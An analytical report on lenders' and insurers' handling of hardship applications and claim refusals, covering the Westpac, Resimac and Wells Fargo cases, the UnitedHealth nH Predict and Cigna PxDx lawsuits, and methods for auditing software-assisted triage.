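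### The 21-day rule

*Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Westpac Banking Corporation* (McEvoy, 2026), a Federal Court judgment, sets out the Australian rule and applies it to the bank. Under section 72 of the National Credit Code, borrowers who can't meet their repayments can tell the lender, orally or in writing. The lender doesn't have to change the loan, but it normally has to answer in writing within 21 days, unless the two sides agree on relief lasting no more than 90 days.

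Borrowers don't need any special words to report hardship. ASIC's *Hardship, hard to get help* (2024), a review of ten large home lenders, stresses that telling anyone at the lender is enough, including a branch employee or a debt collector acting for it.

The wait can grow from 21 days to nine weeks if the lender wants more information, because it has 21 days to ask, the borrower has 21 days to reply, and the lender then has another 21 days to decide. In many cases a lender that has received an application can't start enforcement until 14 days after it refuses in writing. An unanswered application should therefore protect the borrower, but only if the people collecting the debt know it exists.

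Since March 2019, each further day without an answer has counted as a separate breach. ASIC calculated that Westpac's theoretical maximum penalty was about $3,299 trillion, but McEvoy sensibly did not treat that figure as a guide.

### How Westpac lost the applications

From October 2015, customers of Westpac and its St George, BankSA and Bank of Melbourne brands could apply through a form on the bank's websites. A system called OneClick was supposed to process each form and pass it to other automated systems, which varied by loan type. The form then went to the Customer Assist team, whose staff decided what help to give.

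Four software faults broke this chain. Network failures and a batching error stopped some forms in OneClick's database from reaching a shared drive. A misconfigured transfer held up others between that drive and the next system, App105. The website accepted forms without a valid account number, and these went no further. Other forms contained data in a format that the collections systems couldn't load, so staff had nothing to act on.

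Employees also made three kinds of mistake. Westpac had a reconciliation report that showed missing applications, but staff didn't raise them with the teams that could have acted. After the bank discovered the fault between OneClick and the shared drive, it relied on staff to forward the stuck forms by hand, and they missed some. Because of this workaround, some forms reached the team 15 days after the customer had sent them, which left six days to decide. Staff also made various other errors in which they took no action on an application.

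Lost data also led to some refusals. On at least 61 occasions, Westpac declined an application for lack of information that the customer had provided on the original form. Requiring a qualified person to make every refusal wouldn't necessarily have helped these borrowers, since that person may never have seen what they wrote.

Westpac lost or mishandled at least 1,013 applications from 1,003 customers, and in 277 cases it gave a written decision late or not at all. The bank called the number of affected customers "extremely small", because it had received about 88,975 online applications in the period. The proportions were small, at about 0.3% for the 277 cases and 1.1% for the 1,013 applications. But McEvoy pointed out that the errors were random, so the number was low partly because of luck.

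### Sixteen complaints and a phone call

Westpac identified the fault between OneClick and the shared drive on 31 January 2022, after a customer phoned to ask about an application. McEvoy accepted that the failures might well have continued if the customer had not called.

Westpac had many earlier warnings. Between September 2017 and January 2022 it received 16 complaints about unanswered applications, some from people who complained twice. Some employees had known since at least December 2018 that many applications weren't reaching the team. Staff logged incidents in 2018, 2020 and 2021, but the bank didn't properly investigate whether they had a common cause. Senior managers learned of the problem only in February 2022, and the bank didn't review the whole process until April 2023.

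Westpac argued in court that it could not realistically be expected to find a wider problem from 16 complaints. McEvoy wrote that some of the bank's submissions had "a certain tin-eared quality". He accepted that Westpac hadn't acted deliberately, but found it grossly negligent.

Meanwhile, Westpac's collections process kept running. The bank sold affected customers' accounts to debt purchasers on at least 21 occasions and recorded adverse repayment information on the credit files of at least 22 customers. Ten people became bankrupt or entered a formal debt agreement after applying for help, and the bank hadn't considered their requests. Nobody can know how many of them would have recovered with a few months' relief.

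Westpac apologised and paid about $1.74 million in refunds and compensation to a wider group than the 277. These payments couldn't undo all the harm, because the bank can't retrospectively remove someone from the national insolvency register.

In May 2026, the court ordered Westpac to pay a penalty of 26 million Australian dollars. ASIC had asked for $30 million and Westpac had suggested $10 million. The penalty was less than a day and a half's earnings for the bank, based on its 2023 profit of almost $7.2 billion. A more useful comparison is with the roughly $15 million that Westpac said it had invested in replacing its online hardship systems. On those figures, fixing the systems early would have been cheaper, which is what other lenders should learn from the penalty.

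The court also required an independent expert to check Westpac's repairs. The bank had a month to make them adequate, another month to appoint the expert, and six months after that to give ASIC the expert's report. If it uses all the time allowed, ASIC will receive the report in January 2027, more than eleven years after the first applications went astray.

Westpac replied, in comments quoted in MPA's *Westpac cops $26m fine for hardship failures spanning six years*, that it had reported the problems itself and had received about 695,000 requests for hardship help in the period. It deserves some credit for the self-reporting. The bank told ASIC about the first fault 31 days after identifying it, so the long delay came before anyone senior knew about the fault.

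Two other major banks have paid penalties for late responses to hardship applications. ASIC's *NAB and AFSH penalised $15.5 million for failing customers facing financial hardship* (2025) describes 345 applications that National Australia Bank (NAB) and a subsidiary failed to answer within 21 days between 2018 and 2023. That case involved human error rather than defective systems, and the parties agreed that customers suffered no ascertainable loss. ANZ paid $40 million for failing to respond to hundreds of applications, in some cases for more than two years, and for lacking proper hardship processes, according to ASIC's *Federal Court orders Westpac to pay $26 million penalty for hardship failures* (2026).

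### Resimac's standard form

ASIC's case against Resimac, which manages home loans for a non-bank lender, concerns borrowers who received an answer, unlike those in the Westpac case. ASIC's *Concise Statement* (2025) alleges that Resimac responded to almost every applicant by sending a standard form about income, expenses, assets and debts, and requesting documents such as payslips and bank statements. The statement also alleges that Resimac typically refused an application without assessing it if the borrower returned nothing within 21 days.

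Resimac's own register for January 2022 to mid-February 2024 contains about 1,800 of these refusals, or 83% of all recorded refusals and 40% of all applications. Those percentages imply about 4,500 applications and 2,170 refusals, about 370 of them for other reasons.

ASIC quotes a woman who had told Resimac that she was having a breakdown: "I can barely make a phone call. I can't do reams of paperwork." Resimac sent her the usual request and later refused her application because she hadn't returned anything. It also refused a man with advanced cancer, who has since died, after he told the company that the form was too difficult and that his medication was affecting his thinking.

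Another woman called to say that her husband had emptied their shared account. An employee recorded a "red flag alert" for domestic violence, but the company still sent her the form. This detail is the most relevant to AI because software that detects signs of abuse or illness in a phone call would produce much the same flag. The flag would not help the borrower if the company still sent the form.

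In October 2023, Resimac adopted a policy that said vulnerable customers didn't need to complete a statement of their finances and that staff could accept information by phone. ASIC alleges that the old practice typically continued until at least 15 February 2024. If so, an inspector who read only the policy would have missed the problem.

No court has ruled on these allegations. Broker Daily's *Resimac admits it ‘could have been better’ following ASIC penalty* refers to a penalty in its headline, but the court hasn't imposed one. ASIC (2025) lists the next case management hearing for 11 December 2026, almost 19 months after it filed the case.

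ASIC also has a harder legal task against Resimac than it had against Westpac. The Code lets a lender ask for relevant information and requires the borrower to provide it, which gives Resimac an argument. ASIC relies instead on the broader duty to act efficiently, honestly and fairly. It has to show that a standard request was unfair to vulnerable people in particular circumstances, whereas proving a missed deadline is mostly a matter of counting days. ASIC says this is its first case over how a licensee assesses hardship applications. A claim that a model had ranked borrowers badly would probably have to rest on the same broad duty.

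### Wells Fargo's wrong number

At Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, staff processed the applications that arrived, but the software made a calculation error. The bank used it to work out whether borrowers facing foreclosure qualified for a loan modification, meaning a lasting change such as a lower interest rate or a longer term. The software applied the tests of government-backed relief programmes, and its calculation overstated the lawyers' fees for the foreclosure.

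Lenders normally add such costs to the debt when they modify a loan, so an inflated fee can make an affordable loan look unaffordable. Suppose a programme caps the new payment at $1,000 a month, and the correct payment would be $995. If fees are overstated by $2,000, spreading that amount over 40 years at 4% interest adds about $8 a month. This raises the payment to $1,003, so the borrower fails the test.

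Wells Fargo disclosed the error to investors in August 2018, nearly three years after correcting it in October 2015. It said that since 2010 it had wrongly refused or failed to offer mortgage modifications to about 625 customers, and had foreclosed on about 400 of them. By November 2018, a wider review had found related errors that lasted until April of that year, raising the totals to about 870 customers and 545 foreclosures.

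Wells Fargo first set aside US$8 million for redress, or about $12,800 for each of the 625 customers. In 2020 it agreed to pay $18.5 million to settle a lawsuit by borrowers who had lost their homes. Two years later, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said that the bank had wrongly denied thousands of loan modifications over at least seven years and had known of the problem for years before addressing it. Some of those denials may have been caused by other errors. The regulator's order covered failings across the bank and included nearly $200 million in redress for mortgage customers.

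Complaints were unlikely to expose this fault. The refused borrowers did get an answer, and Wells Fargo never charged them the inflated fees, so the wrong number didn't appear on any bill. Someone had to check the calculation itself to find it. A trained model is even harder to check, because the mistake may not be in any single line of code.

### What ASIC's reviews changed

Court cases show how a few systems failed. ASIC's reviews of lenders cover far more borrowers, and they found that the process itself drove many people away. In 2023, 30 large lenders recorded more than 444,000 hardship notices. ASIC reported in 2024 that about 35% of customers either withdrew after applying or were refused because they hadn't responded. Some lenders demanded long forms and extensive documents even for short-term relief.

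The reviewers also found conditions much like Westpac's at other lenders. Some of the ten home lenders had old, complex systems that contributed to breaches. Most couldn't point to ways they had used complaints to improve their policies and processes.

ASIC gave the ten lenders individual feedback and made them write improvement plans. Where it thought necessary, it asked for independent assurance that the changes had been made and had worked. ASIC's *Hardship, not as hard to get help* (2025) compares the 18 months to June 2025 with the 18 months before the first review came out. Three of the ten lenders had cut their drop-out rates by more than 40%, and six were approving applications faster on average. Recorded home loan notices rose by 58%, partly because of the cost of living but also, in ASIC's view, because lenders had become better at recognising them.

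One lender that had compared badly with the others started tailoring its requests for information and taking financial details over the phone where it could. Its drop-out rate fell from 60% to 35%, and its average time to approve an application fell from 17 days to 7. This large improvement only brought the lender to the average that had worried ASIC.

Three lenders had previously requested large amounts of paperwork by default and in many cases hadn't used it. This supports ASIC's broader argument about standard forms, because it suggests that lenders could drop much of the paperwork without losing anything they needed. But the reform is incomplete. Financial counsellors and consumer groups still told ASIC (2025) that some lenders took a "cookie-cutter approach", and the second review mentions lenders that give three months' relief and then refer the borrower to a debt helpline.

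### Software that looks for hardship

Most documented uses of AI in hardship, such as the call summaries in ASIC's survey of AI, come before the decision. ASIC's hardship review, from about the same time, describes five banks that sorted customers even earlier, rating their risk of falling into difficulty before they asked for help.

The banks based their risk ratings on indicators such as the size of the debt compared with income, recent late payments, shrinking savings, a fall in income, or the start of welfare payments, and updated the ratings periodically. They generally contacted low-risk customers by text, call or app message, and tried to call higher-risk customers to discuss their options. Some lenders also used risk categories after a missed payment to decide whom to phone first. ASIC doesn't say whether trained models or fixed rules produced the ratings, or how often they were right.

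Early contact could help customers a lot. At some lenders that communicated more actively, fewer customers were already in arrears when they first asked for help, although ASIC notes that other factors may explain this. But the ratings can miss sudden hardship. The woman whose husband emptied their account might have been rated low risk until the day he did so.

Software might do more for borrowers whose requests for help have gone unnoticed. At one lender, the customer advocate, an employee who reviews how customers are treated, examined 20 randomly chosen files of people on ordinary repayment arrangements and found that staff had missed a hardship notice or a sign of hardship in nine. The hardship team agreed with five of these findings and wanted to look further at the other four. A tool that searched every collections call for the same signs could find many more people, and the advocate's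 random sample would be a good way to test it.

### Enforced, but years late

This record supports defenders of existing duties. The 21-day rule applied to OneClick, which an AI statute probably wouldn't have covered. ASIC secured $81.5 million in penalties from three major banks and used its existing powers to persuade lenders to simplify their processes.

But the duties did little to help Westpac's customers in time. The bank began losing applications in 2015, found the main cause in 2022, and received its penalty in 2026. Someone who needs three months' relief after losing a job needs an answer within weeks. The rule that a named bank executive must be accountable for hardship arrangements came into force only in 2024, and that executive can act only if they know applications are missing.

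The evidence therefore favours keeping the broad duties and adding checks that reveal breaches much sooner. ASIC's reviews also suggest that a regulator with regular data can change lenders' behaviour faster than a lawsuit can. The first review began in late 2023 and some lenders had improved markedly by mid-2025, while the Westpac case, filed in September 2023, took until May 2026. The threat of lawsuits may have encouraged those improvements, so the two methods aren't really alternatives.

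The most useful check at Westpac would have been a daily count of forms submitted against files opened by the team. The bank received about 32 online applications a day, few enough for someone to match each one to a file. The 21-day period should start when the customer submits the form, and any application still undecided after 14 days should go to a manager. Westpac's reconciliation report shows that producing a list isn't enough unless one person is responsible for it and the bank escalates anything that person leaves unresolved.

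Sending a test application through the system each week would have been a weaker safeguard than a full count. If 1.1% of applications went missing at random, a weekly test would take about 88 weeks on average to detect the problem, while a full count could reveal the first missing application the next day.

Complaints could have exposed the problem earlier too. Westpac had received three of the 16 complaints by 13 March 2019. If three similar complaints had been enough to trigger an investigation, one would have started almost three years before the bank found the fault. Westpac could also have searched OneClick's database for a hardship form before selling any customer's debt. Where the form was still there, finding it would have stopped the sale and revealed the broken transfer.

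The other two lenders needed different checks. A monthly count of reasons for refusal would have shown Resimac's managers that most refusals were for not returning one particular form. Wells Fargo could have compared the fees in a sample of its calculations with lawyers' invoices and the programmes' limits. A lender that uses a model to rank hardship applications would need to follow some low-ranked borrowers and count how many fell into arrears or lost their homes while they waited.

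Regulators can run some of these comparisons from outside. ASIC found that the banks in its data collection recorded between 32 and 187 home loan hardship notices for every billion dollars lent. Differences between the banks' customers explain part of that gap, but a bank with few notices may also be failing to recognise or receive applications. ASIC has since stopped collecting this data, which ran to June 2025. If a lender's new triage software began losing or burying applications now, ASIC would again depend heavily on the lender to notice and report it.

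## Do appeals and courts put wrong refusals right?

Patients in Medicare Advantage plans usually win when they appeal a refusal, but most refusals go unchallenged. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests in full or in part that year, or 7.7% of the total. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of those refusals, up from 7.5% in 2019, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly.

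That is about 380,000 successful appeals in a year, which is good evidence for the view that applicants need a practical way to contest a result. About 3.6 million refusals went unappealed. The share of refusals appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS Health, and the share of appeals that succeeded ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene.

These figures are a poor guide to disability or property claims. A doctor's office can sometimes win a prior authorisation appeal by sending one missing test result. The warehouse worker would have to show what she can and can't do at work, which may take new medical reports and an assessment of the jobs open to her. KFF's figures also don't separate refusals that involved software from those that didn't.

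### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 claims, and claimants appeal 100 of the refusals and win 80. If every appeal ruling is correct, 80 of those refusals were wrong and 20 were right, but nobody has checked the other 900. The overturn rate is 80%, but the share of all 1,000 refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 8%, if the other 900 were all right, to 98%, if they were all wrong.

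The true figure depends on who appeals. If people appeal mainly when they have a strong case, the other 900 refusals will be wrong less often. If 40% of them were wrong, half the rate among appealed refusals, the insurer would have wrongly refused 440 claims in all. But people also abandon strong cases because they are too ill to pursue them, can pay for the treatment themselves, or don't know that they can appeal.

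A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the first decision was careless, either. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the service. If a surgeon's office forgets to attach a scan, the insurer may reasonably refuse the operation and then approve it when the scan arrives, though the patient needed it all along and had to wait. Insurers also decide the appeals in KFF's figures themselves, and an insurer might give way on a doubtful case because arguing would cost more than paying.

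For Medicare Advantage in 2024, the same arithmetic gives a range of 9% to 98%. Traditional Medicare has a much lower overturn rate, but its range is almost as wide. In 2022, its patients and providers appealed 6.4% of prior authorisation refusals and won 28.7% of those appeals, so between 2% and 95% of the refusals could have been wrong. A low overturn rate therefore doesn't prove that an insurer's refusals are sound.

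### The alleged 90% error rate

The best-known figure about nH Predict comes from a lawsuit, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth refuses care using a model that it knows "has a 90% error rate". According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), this rate is based on an allegation that more than 90% of claim refusals are reversed on appeal.

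The complaint also states that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures were right, patients would appeal 200 of every 100,000 refusals and win 180. Those appeals would establish that 180 refusals, or 0.18% of the total, were wrong, and would leave 99,800 unexamined.

The 0.2% appeal rate is probably too low for these patients. Healthcare Dive attributes it to a KFF analysis of refusals in 2021, but KFF's Medicare Advantage series shows rates of 7.5% for 2019 and 11.5% for 2024. If patients appealed 10% of refusals and won 90% of those appeals, between 9% and 99% of all refusals could be wrong, depending on how many of the unappealed ones were wrong.

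Even if UnitedHealth had wrongly refused all these patients, 90% would not be the model's error rate, because nH Predict also makes forecasts, accurate or not, for patients whose care the insurer keeps paying for. To measure the model's accuracy, clinicians who hadn't seen the forecasts would have to judge how many days of care each patient needed.

None of this clears UnitedHealth, which refused 12.8% of prior authorisation requests in 2024, the highest share among the large insurers KFF compared. But it received relatively few requests per member, and KFF found that insurers with fewer requests tended to refuse a larger share of them. That could mean UnitedHealth requires prior authorisation mainly where the need for care is doubtful.

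### What survived in the Lokken case

Patients and the estates of patients who had died filed the lawsuit in November 2023. UnitedHealth had refused to pay for the patients' care after they left hospital. Some paid for it themselves and others went without, and the plaintiffs allege that the refusals led to worse injuries and, in some cases, death. They say UnitedHealth used the nH Predict tool in place of doctors and made its employees follow it under threat of dismissal.

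Their complaint also describes how patients can win an appeal and still be refused. Medicare offers four levels of appeal. The first two go to an independent review organisation, the third to an administrative law judge and the last to the Medicare Appeals Council. According to the plaintiffs, UnitedHealth sent patients a new refusal as soon as they overturned the old one. It also allegedly paid the few claims that neared the final level, to prevent any case from finishing the process and going to court.

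Patients normally have to complete all four levels of appeal before they can sue, and none of the plaintiffs had. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim waived that requirement. At that stage he had to assume that their allegations were true. If they were, further appeals would be futile and the delay could cause harm that no later payment would repair.

He still dismissed five of their seven claims. Federal Medicare law overrides state law on how these plans decide what to cover, so he couldn't use state law to judge whether UnitedHealth's refusals were reasonable. The other two claims, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith implied in the contract, survived because UnitedHealth told members in its plan documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care. A court can decide whether the company kept that promise without ruling on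 Medicare's coverage standards.

This is a narrow basis for a case about wrong refusals. The plaintiffs could win by showing that software made the decisions, without proving that any patient needed more care. If doctors made the decisions, the claims could fail even if hundreds of patients went home too early. An insurer whose documents promised nothing about clinicians might not have faced these claims.

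UnitedHealth's main defence is that doctors made every refusal. The company says nH Predict helps staff plan a patient's discharge, for instance by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment in time. It says its medical directors have never relied on the tool to refuse prior authorisation, and that care coordinators stopped using it in those reviews in May 2023. New medical directors get eight to twelve weeks of training, including in how to apply Medicare's criteria.

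In the parties' joint *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), UnitedHealth also reserves its legal defences that Medicare law blocks the remaining claims too, that the plaintiffs should have finished their appeals, and that they sued the wrong companies.

### The March 2026 disclosure order

UnitedHealth wanted to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in decisions about the named plaintiffs. The court refused, and the two sides then disputed seven categories of documents and names. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ruled on them in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026).

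| Category | What UnitedHealth must hand over | What the judge refused |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and training | Nursing home claims policies and staff training since January 2017, and documents that discuss or analyse nH Predict | Records on types of hospital where it doesn't use the tool, and a broad request about accepted medical standards |
| Development of nH Predict | How it works, its goals and expected benefits, whether the company meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and who developed it | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
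| Purchase of naviHealth and finances | Documents on buying the company to handle care after hospital, and on projected savings from that care | The companies' overall value, revenue and profits |
| Investigations | Government investigations into nH Predict or other AI used on these claims | Internal investigations related to other algorithms or AI tools |
| Staff incentives | Evaluation, pay and disciplinary records since November 2017 for coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this care | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
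| Oversight | The internal AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, and its members' names | Nothing |
| People involved | Names and contact details of staff who helped decide to end coverage for 300 members of the proposed class, and the names of those who train staff to use the tool | Names of the thousands of staff involved across the whole class |

The records on staff incentives may be the most useful. Elkins found the coordinators' records directly relevant, over UnitedHealth's objection. They should show how widely naviHealth applied the length-of-stay target that former employees described, and what happened to employees who missed it.

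UnitedHealth began using nH Predict in July 2019, and the plaintiffs can now compare its practices before and after that date. Elkins cited a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and the tool. The increase is a reason to look closely at what changed, but it doesn't prove that the extra refusals were wrong.

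Without the data and source code, the plaintiffs can't rerun the model to test its forecasts. That limit makes sense in a dispute about who made the decisions, but it means the case could end without anyone establishing how accurate nH Predict is.

Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, advise insurers to make sure their practices match what their policies promise. An insurer could do that by giving its doctors more time or by deleting the promise. Medicare Advantage plans would gain little by deleting it, since federal rules require a suitable professional to review their refusals anyway. A property insurer might be freer to delete it.

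Lawyers who act for policyholders expect the ruling to extend to other kinds of insurance claim. National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) argues that a property owner could ask for the same kinds of records to find out whether software had replaced the adjuster's judgement. That seems plausible, and the property owner would have one advantage over the Lokken plaintiffs, because Medicare law wouldn't block a claim that the insurer had acted unreasonably. The case therefore wouldn't have to depend on a sentence in the policy.

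### Where the case stands

UnitedHealth was supposed to produce the documents by 30 March. The judge extended the deadline to 29 April because some records went back almost nine years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*.

The plaintiffs must next persuade the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave them until 31 December 2026 to ask, with written arguments running into May 2027 and the case ready for trial around 6 December 2027. On 1 September she extended a deadline for the plaintiffs' experts by a month and told the parties to propose other new dates (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026). A decision on the class is therefore unlikely before the middle of 2027, about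 three and a half years after the lawsuit began.

At the same hearing, she let UnitedHealth add a defence called the filed-rate doctrine, which broadly stops people from claiming damages over a price that a regulator has approved. The defence matters because the plaintiffs argue, in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), that members overpaid for their plans because they paid for decisions by clinicians and didn't get them. As an alternative way to calculate their losses, the plaintiffs propose compensation for the harm caused by the breach of contract.

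If the court accepts the overpayment theory, members could get back part of their premiums whether or not the refusals were right. Someone who spent $20,000 on a nursing home after a wrong refusal might get the same few hundred dollars as someone the insurer was right to refuse. That would penalise UnitedHealth for breaking a promise, but it would cover little of the first patient's loss.

### What the court allowed against Cigna

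*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, the case over PxDx, has gone a little further on what counts as a doctor's decision. Members of health plans that Cigna administered sued in July 2023 for unpaid benefits. They also alleged that Cigna had breached its fiduciary duty to act in plan members' interests and had broken California's unfair competition law.

The plans said that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that this had happened, because its doctors used PxDx to refuse the claims. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that, even assuming Cigna had wide discretion to interpret the plans, their plain language didn't let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

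Drozd also let the claim proceed under California's rule that only licensed professionals may refuse care as medically unnecessary. He thought a doctor who allegedly spent 1.2 seconds on a request couldn't even oversee the algorithm. This is the clearest judicial support so far for the view that a signature alone isn't human review. But he was deciding whether the allegations were enough for the lawsuit to continue, and nobody has proved them at trial. Cigna (2025) denies in its formal answer that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law.

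But Drozd dismissed all the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs hadn't identified the terms in their plans that entitled them to payment. According to Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed*, he gave them permission to try again, and in the claims he let through they seek a change in how Cigna handles claims rather than payment. The plaintiffs could therefore stop Cigna's doctors from signing refusals in batches and still not recover the cost of their tests.

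Three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, couldn't pursue the claims about PxDx. A Cigna medical officer stated that the company sends a separate letter whenever it refuses a claim through PxDx, and that it had sent none to these three. They suspected that Cigna often concealed its use of the system but had no evidence that it did. Their experience supports the argument for a right to know, because patients who can't show that software handled their claim may be unable to challenge how it did so.

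Two plaintiffs remained by August 2026. The parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) reports that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and that its witnesses would testify once for this case and a similar one in Connecticut. The parties proposed that the plaintiffs file their arguments for certifying a class by 29 October 2026 and that written arguments end in March 2027.

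### Disability claimants and the insurer's file

A worker who sues over disability benefits from an employer's plan is unlikely to see anywhere near 2.1 million pages. The same federal law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), governs her case, but she is usually asking for her own benefits rather than challenging how the insurer handles everyone's claims. Courts generally decide such cases on the administrative record, the file the insurer had when it made its final decision.

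A ruling of 14 July 2026 shows how strictly a court can apply this. Kline, Strauss and Lantz (2026), in *The Friday Five*, describe the case of Dominic De Mello, who worked for a New York law firm and claimed disability benefits for long COVID. First Unum refused his claim after three doctors reviewed his file. He asked for evidence from outside the file, arguing that the insurer had a conflict of interest because it both decides claims and pays them.

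The court held that such a conflict isn't enough on its own, and that a claimant must also specifically allege another problem, such as a lack of set criteria for deciding appeals or a failure to keep written review procedures. The same month, a Michigan court repeated that ERISA claimants generally can't get outside evidence, with a narrow exception for challenges to the insurer's procedure.

Neither case involved software, as far as the lawyers' account shows, but the rule would be especially hard on someone who suspects that software influenced her refusal. The warehouse worker's file might contain her medical records, the examiner's notes and the refusal letter, but not the ranking that led the examiner to open her claim that week or the target the examiner had to meet. She would need to make a specific allegation to get those records, which she might not be able to do without seeing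 them first.

Her best chance comes before she sues, during her appeal to the insurer, when she can ask for any forecast, score or summary that software produced about her. If the insurer hands it over, it becomes part of the file the judge will read. If the insurer refuses, her request and its reply should be in the file, and she has a better argument that the procedure was unfair. She could also claim a breach of fiduciary duty, as the Cigna plaintiffs did, but she would probably need to point to a term in her plan that the insurer broke by using software.

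A claimant can still win on the file alone. Laura Cyr began receiving disability benefits from Reliance Standard in 2001 for a back condition, and the insurer stopped them in 2021. On 15 July 2026, a California court found that she was still disabled. It gave more weight to doctors who had examined her than to those who had reviewed her records for the insurer. It also criticised the insurer for assessing whether she could do a desk job in general, when the test under her policy was whether she could do her own job as a vice-president.

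Cyr won without an inquiry into how the insurer had chosen her claim for review, but the ruling came five years after her benefits stopped. The insurer, Reliance, is EvolutionIQ's first customer, but the account of the ruling doesn't include Reliance's reason for reviewing a claim it had been paying for 20 years. The review may have been routine.

Other claimants lose in court because of weak evidence in their file. Two days later, an Illinois court ruled against Tiffany Scorzo, a former Starbucks employee with multiple sclerosis, because her evidence described symptoms without showing how they limited her ability to work. It helps claimants to know this before an appeal, which is often their last chance to add evidence.

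### Appeals written with AI

Language models could make appeals much easier to write, both for patients and for doctors and hospitals, which already have tools to help. In KFF's national figures, the share of refusals that were appealed fell slightly, from 11.7% in 2023 to 11.5% in 2024. But those years are too early to show the effect of tools that have spread since, and the figures don't record which appeals were written with AI.

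A high success rate would be weak evidence that such a tool helps. If it selects the strongest cases, its appeals will succeed more often than average even if its letters are no better than the patients' own. A tool that helps many people could also lower the success rate. If, out of 1,000 refusals, the number appealed rises from 100 to 300 and the number overturned rises from 80 to 180, the success rate falls from 80% to 60%, but 100 more people get what they asked for.

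A fair test would offer the tool to a randomly chosen half of the people an insurer refuses and compare how many in each half are eventually paid. The count should include people who never appeal, since much of the tool's potential benefit is in getting more people to appeal. The test should also record how long payment took, because insurers may respond more slowly if they receive many automated appeals.

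For disability claimants, the quality of the evidence matters more than how well the appeal letter is written. A model could write the warehouse worker a fluent letter about her back pain without prompting her to get a report from her surgeon on how much she can lift. If she lost that appeal and went to court, she might be unable to add the report. A good tool would therefore start by listing any missing evidence, and would check every medical fact in the letter against her records.

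### Reviewing the refusals that nobody appealed

More appeals would only slowly reduce the uncertainty about wrong refusals. An insurer or regulator could learn far more by having independent experts reassess a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

Suppose an insurer refuses 40,000 claims in a year. Claimants appeal 4,000 of the refusals and win 3,200. Depending on how many of the 36,000 unappealed refusals were wrong, the overall share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 8% to 98%. A panel then reviews 400 of the unappealed refusals, chosen at random, and finds that 120 (30%) were wrong. Allowing for chance, the rate among all the unappealed refusals is probably between about 25% and 35%. Adding the successful appeals puts the overall share between about 31% and 39%.

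The reviewers should not work for the insurer or know what the software recommended. Mixing in some approved claims would keep them from assuming that every file is a refusal. They should decide each case twice, first on the records the insurer had and then after asking the claimant's doctor for anything missing. The first answer would show whether the insurer judged the file correctly, and the second whether the person was entitled to the money. If the two answers often differed, the insurer would do more good by asking for missing records before it refuses than by retraining its own reviewers.

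If two experts each spent an hour on every file at $200 an hour, the review would cost $160,000, or $4 for each refusal that year. The insurer should also pay the 120 people it wrongly refused.

Neither lawsuit is likely to produce this evidence. UnitedHealth has offered a sample of class members' records, and experts could decide those cases again, but the surviving claims depend on who made the decisions. CMS is better placed to gather the evidence. It is collecting more detailed data on refusals in a pilot this year and expects to extend the requirement to all Medicare Advantage plans in 2027. Those data will help show which services insurers refuse most often, and CMS could use them to draw a random sample of unappealed refusals to nursing home patients, starting with the insurers that refuse the most.

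## Can an audit show that triage is accurate and fair?

Reassessing a sample of refusals can show how often an insurer refuses people it should have paid, but not whether the software sent the right claims to an examiner or whether honest people in one group waited longer than those in another. Supporters of system testing want to use audits to answer those questions, but several common audit methods can't, because insurers seldom learn the truth about claims that nobody investigated.

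### Logs, overrides and blind review

The most basic method is to keep a log that lets an auditor reconstruct a single case. The log for the warehouse worker's claim would need to hold the data as it stood on the day of her forecast, including the wrong surgery date, as well as the model version, the score, the threshold, and what the examiner saw and changed. The auditor could then rerun the forecast with the right date and see whether the software would still have referred her claim. The insurer's current records wouldn't be enough, because someone may have corrected the date since.

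*Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (Richardson, Meyers and colleagues, 2026) suggests logs for claims triage that show which rules, models and data sources informed each recommendation. It also warns that each extra agent makes a system harder to audit or reproduce. In a system like Allianz's, with separate agents for coverage, weather and fraud, the log would have to record what each agent passed to the next. Otherwise an auditor could see that a payout was wrong but not which agent made the error.

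Even a perfect log is only a record of what happened, so an auditor can't tell from the log alone whether it should have happened. The log also omits applications that never reached the software, which was the problem at Westpac.

Override and overturn rates reflect human judgement, but only about cases that someone chose to question. They are more useful as warnings than as measures of accuracy. If reviewers reject 6% of a model's referrals in May and 2% in June, after the supplier updated the model, the insurer should find out whether the model has improved or the reviewers have stopped checking.

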